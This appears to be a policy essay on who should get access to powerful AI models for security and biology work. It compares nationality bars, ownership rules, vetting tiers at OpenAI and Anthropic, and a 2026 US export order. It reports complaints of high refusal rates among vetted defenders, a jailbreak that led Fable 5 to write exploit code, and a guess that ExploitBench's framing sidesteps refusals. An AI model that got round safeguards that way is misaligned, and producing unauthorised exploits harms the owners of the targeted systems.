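These results depend heavily on how rare misuse is. With 1,000 misusers in the same proportions, the full bar would exclude about 750 innocent people for each misuser it stopped, and the list about 124. The results also depend on how concentrated misuse is by country. The list does well because, in the example, the listed countries account for 40% of the misusers but only 5% of the applicants. If they accounted for only 5% of the misusers, barring them would do no better than the lottery.

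The table also assumes that nobody evades the bar. If half of the 40 misusers from listed countries gained access through a borrowed identity or a front company, the ratio would double to about 2,500 to one, because most of the innocent applicants would still be excluded.

Finally, the example assumes that all misusers do equal harm, but a state hacking unit can do far more damage than a lone thief. This is the best argument for a nationality test. If each misuser from a listed country did 100 times as much harm as any other, the 40 misusers from those countries would cause over 98% of the total. A bar on listed countries would then prevent nearly all the harm if it stopped them, but state hackers are also the best equipped to evade it.

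A ratio of 1,250 to one is not absurd in itself, since airport staff search far more harmless passengers than that for each one who plans an attack. But a search takes only a few minutes, while a bar denies an applicant the whole capability. Weak evidence of this kind is therefore a better reason to look more closely at applicants than to refuse them.

### How existing rules use nationality

Governments have also had to decide whether to use nationality as the test for access to dangerous pathogens, sensitive university research and weapons technology. None of the three rules below excludes all foreigners.

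| Rule | Who has to pass a check | Part that nationality plays | What else counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Everyone, including US citizens | Bars nationals of a few listed states, except permanent residents | Criminal record, suspected links to terrorism or a foreign power, training |
| UK Academic Technology Approval Scheme | Students and researchers from non-exempt countries | Decides who has to apply | Studies, employment, publications, funding, referees |
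| US arms regulations, section 126.18 | Staff of approved foreign recipients | Spares people who hold only allied nationalities | Travel, contacts, income and residence in restricted countries |

Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, that the US government considers a severe threat. Anyone who wants to handle one needs approval from the health or agriculture authorities, and the Attorney General must first assess the person's security risk. The regulation, *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* (eCFR), also requires suitable training or experience. Approval lasts at most three years, and a person who loses it can appeal.

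The U.S. Code defines nine kinds of "restricted person" who cannot have access. They include fugitives, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. Part of one category depends on nationality and covers citizens of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of international terrorism, unless they are permanent residents of the United States. For years, that list has included Iran and North Korea but not China. Chinese virologists can therefore apply for access, and American virologists have to apply too. The same category also covers anyone who acts for the government of a designated country, regardless of their nationality.

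Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) uses nationality to decide who needs a check. It applies mainly to postgraduate study and research that could help someone develop advanced weapons. The *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence, computer science and microbiology among its subjects. Citizens of 38 countries are exempt. Other applicants describe their planned research, past studies, jobs, publications and funding, and name two referees. According to the government's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, a decision takes at least 30 working days and there is no fast track.

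An Indian doctoral student in machine learning therefore loses at least six weeks but may well get her place. A British student on the same course faces no check under the scheme, however worrying his background, so the scheme can miss a dangerous citizen just as a full bar on foreigners can. Innocent foreigners fare much better than under a full bar, because they have a chance to show that they are harmless.

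Section 126.18 is narrower. It applies when a US company has permission to send unclassified military technology to a foreign company, such as a Canadian manufacturer, and it determines which of the manufacturer's employees with another country's nationality may see the technology. Under the older policy, such employees needed separate authorisation. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls* (2010) points out that Canadian and British employment laws strictly limit the use of citizenship data. Employers there therefore had trouble complying with both their own country's laws and the US policy.

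The revised rule lets the employer rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. These include regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, business ties, a home or a salary there, and any other act that suggests a risk of diversion. The State Department explained that travel alone would not disqualify an employee, and neither would relatives in such a country if there was no risk of diversion. Relatives who work for its government call for closer scrutiny.

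Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends this approach to AI companies and stresses that nationality alone is no bar. The eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* contains that principle but gives nationality a larger role than Just Security suggests. Employees who hold only the nationalities of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland generally need just a non-disclosure agreement. Screening for contacts is the fallback for employers whose domestic law prevents them from using that exemption. The section also does not apply to foreign employees of US companies, so a US AI developer could copy the method but not rely on the exemption.

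Some evidence suggests that the older policy targeted the wrong people. When the State Department proposed the change in the Federal Register (2010), it said that most diversions of military items seemed to happen outside approved licences, rather than through properly screened employees with a second nationality. But those employees had already been through the stricter system, which may partly explain their good record.

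### The argument from foreign talent

Just Security also argued in July 2026 that the United States leads in AI partly because it attracts researchers from abroad, and that rules making companies reluctant to hire them will push them towards competitors, above all in China. It cites a report in The Information that officials had floated barring foreign staff at US developers from frontier models, but that objections from industry kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June.

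*Voices of Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The sample was small, with 50 researchers from China, the largest group, and 14 from India. The figure also includes people who have since become US citizens, whom a nationality test would admit. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) is more useful because it covers citizenship. It found that non-citizens made up nearly half of the graduates with AI-relevant doctorates from US institutions.

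The other figures are much less reliable. Just Security reports that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States. It credits these figures to the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago. The same numbers appear in "Version 3.0" of the tracker, on a site that carries MacroPolo's name. But MacroPolo has closed, and it said in its farewell notice that it would publish no new work on its archived site. The Paulson Institute's own work on the tracker ended with version 2.0, which used papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference.

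Version 3.0 also contradicts the original study by putting the share of China-educated researchers who worked in China in 2019 at 16%. Sheehan, who co-wrote that study, and Zhuang give 37%, with 56% at US institutions. The 29% for 2019 is genuine. There is also a genuine 38% figure, but for a different measure. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites it as the Chinese-educated share of top researchers at US organisations.

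More recent data show almost the opposite of the 72% figure. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that The Economist counted researchers at NeurIPS in 2025 and found that half had started out in China, and that nearly 70% of those with a first degree from China were still there. Just Security's argument still holds in a modified form, because although fewer Chinese researchers now come to the United States, those who do have better alternatives at home and are easier to drive away than they used to be.

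All these conference counts use the place of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* cites Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but studied at Berkeley, so the method would count him as American.

Whether foreign researchers look like an asset or a leak depends partly on which group a study starts with. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and 10 had left for Chinese ones. Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, started with contributors to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found 80 who had a US affiliation at some point in their careers. These 80 were the most accomplished group in the pool, and most of them were in China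 at the time of the study.

The first sample is the better guide to what a typical researcher does, since any study of DeepSeek's contributors will find many people who went back. But an average can also mislead, because one departure can matter more than the others. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

*AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats the competition for AI researchers as largely zero-sum: each Chinese-born researcher whom the United States attracts is one fewer for China. On that view, excluding them helps China even if a few would leak secrets. Nobody knows how many would leave over a bar on model access. Most of Sheehan and Zhuang's sample stayed through years of visa trouble and suspicion, but a bar might be harder to tolerate because a researcher who cannot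 use her employer's best model can hardly do her job.

The talent argument is a strong reason to exempt employees from a nationality bar and vet them individually, but it hardly applies to customers. A software company in Jakarta that loses access to Mythos has a legitimate complaint, even though its engineers would not have helped develop the next Claude model.

### Narrower versions of the test

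Barring only nationals of listed countries avoids most of the harm a full bar does. In the invented example, it excluded about a twelfth as many innocent people as the full bar and stopped half as many misusers. The list has to match the threat. The terrorism list in the select agent rules would do little against Chinese espionage, whereas the US rule on advanced chips covers China and other countries under arms embargoes. Even with a good list, the bar should probably exempt permanent residents, as the select agent rules do.

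Another option is to bar foreigners in general but exempt allies, though governments disagree about which countries qualify. The British scheme exempts South Koreans and Singaporeans, but section 126.18 does not. Turks are exempt under section 126.18, because Turkey belongs to NATO, but not under the British scheme. Neither exempts Indians or Israelis. Such exemptions follow treaties and diplomacy at least as much as evidence about misuse.

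Britain exempts dual nationals if one of their nationalities qualifies and they travel on that passport. The American rule, section 126.18, exempts them only if their nationalities are "exclusively" allied. Someone with French and Iranian citizenship who travels on the French passport is exempt in Britain but not under the American rule. A hostile state can more easily exploit the British rule by sending someone with a second passport, but the American rule penalises people for a citizenship that they may never have used and that some countries make very hard to give up.

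A provider can restrict access by company ownership without checking the nationality of individual users. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving organisations, wherever they operate, whose ownership puts them under the control of a country where it does not offer its models, such as China. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such countries. Anthropic's reason was that the law in those countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

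The argument from compulsion works better for companies than for individuals. A parent company can order a subsidiary to hand over its findings, and the parent's government can give orders to the parent. Since 2021, for example, Chinese rules have required suppliers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. That duty falls on the company, regardless of its engineers' nationality. A rule based on company ownership also leaves a Chinese citizen at an American bank free to work, and it does not require employers to collect nationality data that their countries' laws may protect.

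Anthropic's rule still excludes innocent organisations. Volvo Cars is based in Gothenburg, but the Chinese group Geely owns most of it, so on a literal reading the rule shuts out Volvo's software security staff. A hostile buyer can hold 49% and exercise control through a private agreement, or hide behind nominee owners. The rule's broader wording about control is meant to cover such arrangements, but Anthropic can apply it only after discovering them.

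Ownership is still the most defensible of these variants for programmes that admit only organisations, because owners can direct what an organisation does. The test cannot be applied to individual applicants, who have no parent company.

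## Licences and vetting as the test for access

Applicants who fail vetting can reapply with better evidence, whereas they can do little about their nationality. The security tester at the London bank could show her certificate, the flaws she has reported and her employer's permission to attack its systems. If she abused her access, the provider could revoke it. OpenAI and Anthropic both vet users in this way for security work, but they differ on how far to trust applicants who have no employer to vouch for them.

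### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, writes that the check requires a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. Safeguards then interrupted users who passed the check less often.

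OpenAI explained its thinking in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026). It wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access that it could increasingly automate, and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The top tier gives access to a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

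OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of what each level of access unlocked. A user asked for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The public version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for affected versions. On a vetted account, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asked to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 refused even on the vetted account. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack, which it tried out on a local test service.

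That last request included a web address but no evidence that the user owned the site. If anyone checked her authority to carry out attacks, it was when OpenAI approved her account.

Vetted users still complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. That month, OpenAI reorganised its access levels into two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue switched off the filters that OpenAI ran around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red added models trained specifically for security work, the newest of which was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

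OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test consists of requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
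| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure how often a model responded, not whether its answers worked. They are also a poor measure of Blue's value. Blue removed the outer filters, but GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse nearly everything in this test. Blue users gain on milder tasks, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works, for which OpenAI gives no comparable figure. GPT-5.6-Cyber turns down only one such request in twenty, which offers little protection by itself, so OpenAI has to choose the model's users well and monitor what they do.

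Red access reduces refusals at least as much as it adds skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. But Sol with Blue access did better on the harder ExploitBench, where an agent has to develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack, within the standard limit of 300 turns. This is odd, because Sol refused 98% of the requests in one test. Presumably something about how ExploitBench presents its tasks avoids the refusals, in which case some Blue users could get that kind of help too.

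OpenAI has since made Blue much less useful for anyone who wants the latest models. The position in late November was as follows.

| Models | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
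| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI makes occasional exceptions. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore gets no more help with security work from GPT-6.2 Astra than the public does. In April, OpenAI had said it wanted to serve legitimate defenders "large and small". It probably changed its approach because the models became more dangerous. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

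Even most Red customers may not get the strongest model. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber went to a small number of approved customers when it launched on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This training could provide some of the restraint that GPT-5.6-Cyber seems to lack, given its high completion rate, but only if the user states the scope honestly.

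### What approved users have to accept

OpenAI checks the government ID of individuals who apply for trusted cyber access, runs further know-your-customer checks and looks at signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September, applicants have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that they plug in or tap when they log in. Anyone without one goes back to standard access. The key makes it much harder to take over a researcher's account by tricking her into revealing a password, but it doesn't stop an applicant who lied on the form.

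OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for companies. Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks its eligibility and suitability. Red customers must make staff log in through a single company system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts programmatic requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects.

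Users must also agree to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Security vendors that want to do so need the separate partner programme that Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June.

OpenAI now forbids fewer techniques. In May it said its safeguards would still block credential theft, among other things, even for vetted users. In August it published an example in which GPT-5.6-Cyber answered a request for code that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A thief could use such code to take over someone's logged-in accounts, and a hired tester might need it to show a client that this is possible. OpenAI's abuse policy now also covers ordinary dual-use work if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds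 it. The test is now mostly whether the user has permission, and OpenAI relies heavily on the user's word for that.

That makes monitoring more important, but monitoring can leave sensitive customer data with the provider. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, and a security team's records may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in its own systems. Anthropic exempts some customers and is building a version that keeps the records in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI can also approve customers whose data it does not retain, but for GPT-6 Cyber they generally have to set up a separate form of safety processing.

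### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic's programme covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. All three current tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, and the tier determines how far Anthropic loosens the safeguards.

| Tier | Work it allows | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | None by default | Two days |
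| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

An independent bug hunter with a paid plan can use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards, but would get standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models. Anthropic's approach suits such a user better, but it relies more on classifiers to tell defensive from offensive work, and they have often got this wrong.

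Defense Access requires identity verification, a description of the applicant's security work and some basic account security. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for much more, including background checks on staff and devices that the organisation controls. The evidence depends on who is applying:

- A company's own red team, meaning employees who attack its systems to test them, has to document the company's security programme. An annual report with a cybersecurity section will do, or a bug bounty scheme that has paid outsiders for at least a year. The team also needs certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
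- A testing firm needs just one proof in its own name. It can be an accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue.
- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also has to advertise its services publicly and supply a recent client reference, contract or report.

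The CVE route is lenient. A credit shows that somebody at the firm once found a flaw and reported it properly, which is decent evidence of skill and some evidence of good faith, but a patient attacker could earn one by reporting a minor flaw. The attacker would still have to pass the business verification and leave a record that investigators could follow, so the combined requirements are stronger evidence than the credit alone.

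Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, election interference, attacks that knock a service offline, and any request that states a malicious purpose. Even a firm with Red Team Access needs another approval to work for clients. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and pass on only finished reports or patches, but it does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

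The programme's rules contain no list of eligible countries, although Anthropic's general limits on where it operates and who may own a customer still apply. When the tiers opened, Anthropic said it also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert access or compel the applicant to share it. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The risk of compulsion is the strongest argument for a nationality test. Anthropic's approach improves on such a test by treating that risk as one factor among several and applying it to organisations, but applicants cannot tell how much their country counts against them. OpenAI may be moving the same way. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops the standards for such keys, reports that OpenAI is tightening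 restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, but its rules describe no appeal to anyone else against a refusal or a later withdrawal of access. By contrast, a scientist who loses access to anthrax under the US select agent rules has a right to appeal. Appeals matter because companies can make mistakes. OpenAI, for example, told some users to verify themselves again because of what it called its own error. Those who had lost Blue access had to reapply under the current requirements, and OpenAI warned that they might not get it back. A consultant in the middle of a job for a client could lose the contract over such a mistake.

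Less information is available about access for biologists. They get access to Mythos 5.2 for biology through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, since approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards in place. On its Mythos 5.2 page, Anthropic invites researchers to apply but does not give the criteria, the eligible countries or any way to challenge a refusal.

### Application and invitation

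Anthropic chose the participants in Project Glasswing. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it wanted to give the organisations behind the world's most critical software time to make repairs before similar models reached attackers. Invitations suit that purpose. A browser maker that repairs one flaw protects everyone who installs the update, so a few dozen well-chosen organisations may do more good in the first month than thousands of self-selected applicants. A short list is also easier to supervise.

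The argument for favouring the best-known vendors weakens over time, because they have already had access and the remaining flaws are in thousands of smaller projects that no company could list from memory. Anthropic seems to accept this. When it expanded Glasswing in June to organisations in more than fifteen countries, it said it would prioritise infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. But existing members still have an advantage, because they move into the Specialized tier without a new approval for current models, while newcomers face a review that involves the US government and has no deadline.

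An open application does not guarantee that everyone who qualifies gets in, either. OpenAI considers, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security vendor can make that case more easily than the person who runs a small-town hospital's network, although both are defenders. The criterion is sensible if places are scarce, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise in April not to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

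Anthropic also spreads some of the benefit without licensing more people. Customers on its Enterprise plans can have Mythos 5 scan code they own through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. They never prompt the model, so they cannot ask it to write an exploit. This suits companies that want repairs and have no interest in research. But a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, and anyone can copy an open-source program and present it as their own code. Anthropic therefore still needs to know who its customers are, though less than it would if they had direct access.

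### Two designs for biology

A security customer can name the systems it has permission to test, but a biologist's legitimacy depends on what she intends to do with knowledge or a design, and nobody can authorise her to cause an epidemic. Proposals for biology therefore call for closer scrutiny of the person and her workplace.

Under Carter and Butchello's framework, users of riskier tools give a reason and, before fully downloading the riskiest, describe a specific project. A biologist might give as her reason that her group develops gene therapies. Her project would be narrower, such as designing a shell for one therapeutic virus so that the immune system is less likely to attack it. A reviewer can compare the project with her publications and ask why it requires this tool and not a safer one. If her requests later shift to a different virus, the provider can compare them with the project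 she described.

The weakness is that a software company would need reviewers who know the field to make the comparison, and a small academic group that publishes a design tool is unlikely to have any to spare. A project description also reveals research ideas that a scientist may want to keep from competitors.

*Know Your Scientist*, a proposal from February 2026, would have institutions vouch for their researchers instead. A university has seen a researcher's degree certificates, employs her and can talk to the people who share her laboratory. It can also discipline her, whereas an AI company can only close her account. Anthropic already uses a simple form of this idea for discounts. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution joins the plan for scientists by proving who she is, then adds the other members of her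 laboratory herself. That is adequate for discounted subscriptions, but for dangerous biology a provider would want the institution to take responsibility for the people on the list.

If 200 universities each vouch for 500 researchers, the provider has to assess 200 institutions instead of 100,000 people. But if administrators at one university sign every form without reading it, 500 people get in unchecked. The provider can threaten to suspend the whole university after an incident, which will make administrators more careful, but carrying out the threat would punish 499 people for what one did. If the provider is unwilling to do that, careless universities face little risk of punishment, and every university has good reason to want its own researchers admitted.

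Neither design would obviously have stopped Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters. He had a legitimate project, working on anthrax vaccines at a government laboratory. Both designs do better against outsiders with no scientific career, who would have to invent one and persuade an institution to confirm it. Whether these outsiders pose most of the danger depends on how much the models help untrained people compared with how much they help experts.

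Institutional vetting and outside specialist review seem to work better together. The institution should confirm that someone is who she says she is and does the work she describes, while a specialist outside it should judge whether a high-risk project makes sense. Requiring both checks for every question about viruses would be excessive, and Carter and Butchello's graduated scale is a reasonable guide to when specialist review is justified.

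### Legitimate people who fail

A vetting rule excludes people who lack the required evidence, even if their intentions are good. The published rules for security work would treat these invented applicants as follows.

| Applicant | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bug hunter with a good record | Can apply for Blue, which leaves standard safeguards on the newest models | Can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2 |
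| Student of 19 learning to write exploits | Can apply for Blue only | Can apply for Defense Access, which does not cover writing exploits |
| Testing firm founded eight months ago, with no published findings | Can apply for Red | Falls short of Red Team Access for now |
| The same firm after its first CVE credit | Can apply for Red | Has the required proof of its work |
| A large bank's red team | Can apply for Red, then separately for GPT-6 Cyber | Can apply for Red Team Access, for up to 75 people |

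The student's case is the most awkward because offensive certificates count as evidence for the higher tier, and people earn them by practising attacks. If professionals increasingly practise with AI, students without access will qualify later or less well. A university could apply on her behalf, but Anthropic designed Red Team Access for firms and teams whose core work is offensive, not for classrooms. A training tier that works only against practice machines run by the provider would solve most of this problem at little risk.

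Open-source maintainers attract the most sympathy. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the volunteers whose code those companies use have to cope with whatever automated tools turn up. He is right about GPT-6 Cyber, since an unpaid maintainer cannot apply for it as an individual. But he overstates the role of money, because paying OpenAI does not guarantee access, and maintainers can apply for the lower tier at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies also offer credits towards the costs. Anthropic has set aside $35 million for organisations that help to secure open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion for defenders. However, grant programmes also select their recipients, and a grant committee may be as likely as a vetting team to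 overlook a little-known maintainer.

Rules about documents may matter more than rules about merit for scientists and testers in poor countries. Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or certification directory. It accepts a full, dated document where there is no public link, but a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A Ugandan virologist might work at a public laboratory that doesn't put its staff list online, in a country that doesn't offer the relevant biosafety certificate, yet she may be better placed than anyone in Boston to notice the next outbreak. Under a vouching scheme, her access would depend on whether her laboratory is on the list of recognised institutions, and whoever compiles that list will probably start with universities they know.

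Some of these failures are easy to fix. A provider could let two established scientists vouch for a colleague elsewhere, accept a video call in place of a missing registry entry, or start an unproven applicant with a small allowance and increase it as her record grows. The last option is better suited to security work, where most early misuse would be limited in scale, than to pathogen design, where one answer might be enough to cause serious harm.

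### Who should issue the licence

The provider is well placed to issue licences because it sees how people use the model, can withdraw access within minutes, and can change a bad rule without asking a legislature. But it has little incentive to admit small applicants. A company loses almost nothing by refusing an unknown researcher with a $20 subscription, and it risks a lot of bad publicity and official displeasure if it admits one who turns out to be a criminal. It has more reason to make an effort for a large corporate customer. Even an honest reviewer will therefore tend to reject small applicants in doubtful cases. Every provider also repeats the same checks, so a tester who uses three companies' models has to send her passport to all three.

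Professional bodies already do part of the vetting, because Anthropic accepts their certificates and accreditations as evidence. They can judge skill better than a software company, and a body with a code of conduct can expel a member. But their certificates are better evidence of skill than of honesty. The bodies also depend on fees from the people they certify, which gives them some reason to pass applicants, though established members may want to keep newcomers out.

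A state can check criminal and intelligence records that no company should see, and it can create a proper right of appeal. A statutory credential would also spare users repeated checks. But states are slow, and an official, like a company's reviewer, has more reason to fear clearing an attacker than wrongly turning down a maintainer, because only the first mistake gets reported in newspapers. A national credential also brings back the problem of vetting foreigners. The FBI can search its files on an American, but it knows little about an honest engineer in Jakarta. Friendly governments could vouch for their own defenders. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had partnerships with seven countries, including Poland and South Korea, and with EU institutions. These might provide a starting point, but countries without such a partnership would need another route.

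The select agent rules separate the security assessment from the scientific approval, and vetting for AI access could be divided in a similar way. A state or an accredited checker could clear a person once, a professional body could confirm her competence, and each provider could decide which capabilities her clearance lets her use and monitor how she uses them. A provider could still suspend her immediately if it saw an attack under way, but she could then appeal to someone outside the company. This system makes sense for the few capabilities where admitting one wrong person could do great damage. For the ordinary defensive tiers, the risk doesn't justify it, and a two-day check by the company is preferable.

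The United States has moved towards state involvement without such a division. Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June to set up voluntary review, does not license users, but it gives the government a say in choosing the trusted partners who receive a model early. Developers are formally free to ignore the order, but the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI restricted at the government's request, shows how much a voluntary arrangement can achieve. People outside the small group of partners had no licence test to take, but the effect on them was much the same as failing one.

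Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the government should be able to block a model's deployment. This power would not determine who may use an approved model, but it could reduce the need for user licences, because the government could hold back a model until its safeguards worked well enough for the general public. Anthropic has an interest in the proposal, since it could more easily afford a review costing millions than a new competitor could.

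The most serious reply is that such a power invites favouritism. An administration could delay the model of a company whose executives criticise it and quickly approve a donor's model. It could also favour a bank or a security vendor without blocking any model, by adding it to the list of partners, because a few weeks' early access to a model that finds flaws is worth a lot of money to such companies. Outsiders would struggle to prove either abuse in the United States today, because the framework that officials and developers use to make these choices was still unpublished in mid-October.

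Supporters of a formal blocking power can answer the charge of favouritism by saying that an informal power already exists. A law could set technical tests in advance, require written reasons for a refusal and let a developer challenge them in court, while a private request from the White House has none of these limits. That is a good answer if the law contains them. Without them, a blocking power would be worse than the present arrangement, because a developer that suspected a political motive would lose the right to say no, its only protection under the voluntary order.

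## Legal power: the US order of June 2026

In June 2026 no US statute gave the government a general power to block an AI model or choose who used it. The Commerce Department therefore used export law, which lets it control what foreigners receive but not what an American company sells to Americans. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or take it off the market. They then issued an order about foreign nationals, probably because that was the closest they could get to what they wanted under export law.

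### From launch to settlement

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to a few Project Glasswing partners. Within three days the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers.

The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites an unnamed person close to the White House, who told the news site Semafor that Amazon had raised the alarm and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with officials. Amazon did not confirm this.

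David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers and used to run AI policy at the White House, says officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours and that export controls were a last resort, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

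The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could have either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Spencer Fane, a law firm that later challenged the order in court, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality, so it could avoid any risk of prosecution only by switching both models off for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, because it gave American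 customers a reason to complain too.

About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access.

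Lutnick relented in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, thus returned before the public model, Fable 5, which makes sense if the government trusted the recipients more than the safeguards. Nationality also no longer mattered for employees of Anthropic or a listed organisation. The Indian security tester could apparently use Mythos 5 if her bank was on the list, while a British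 tester at an unlisted bank could not.

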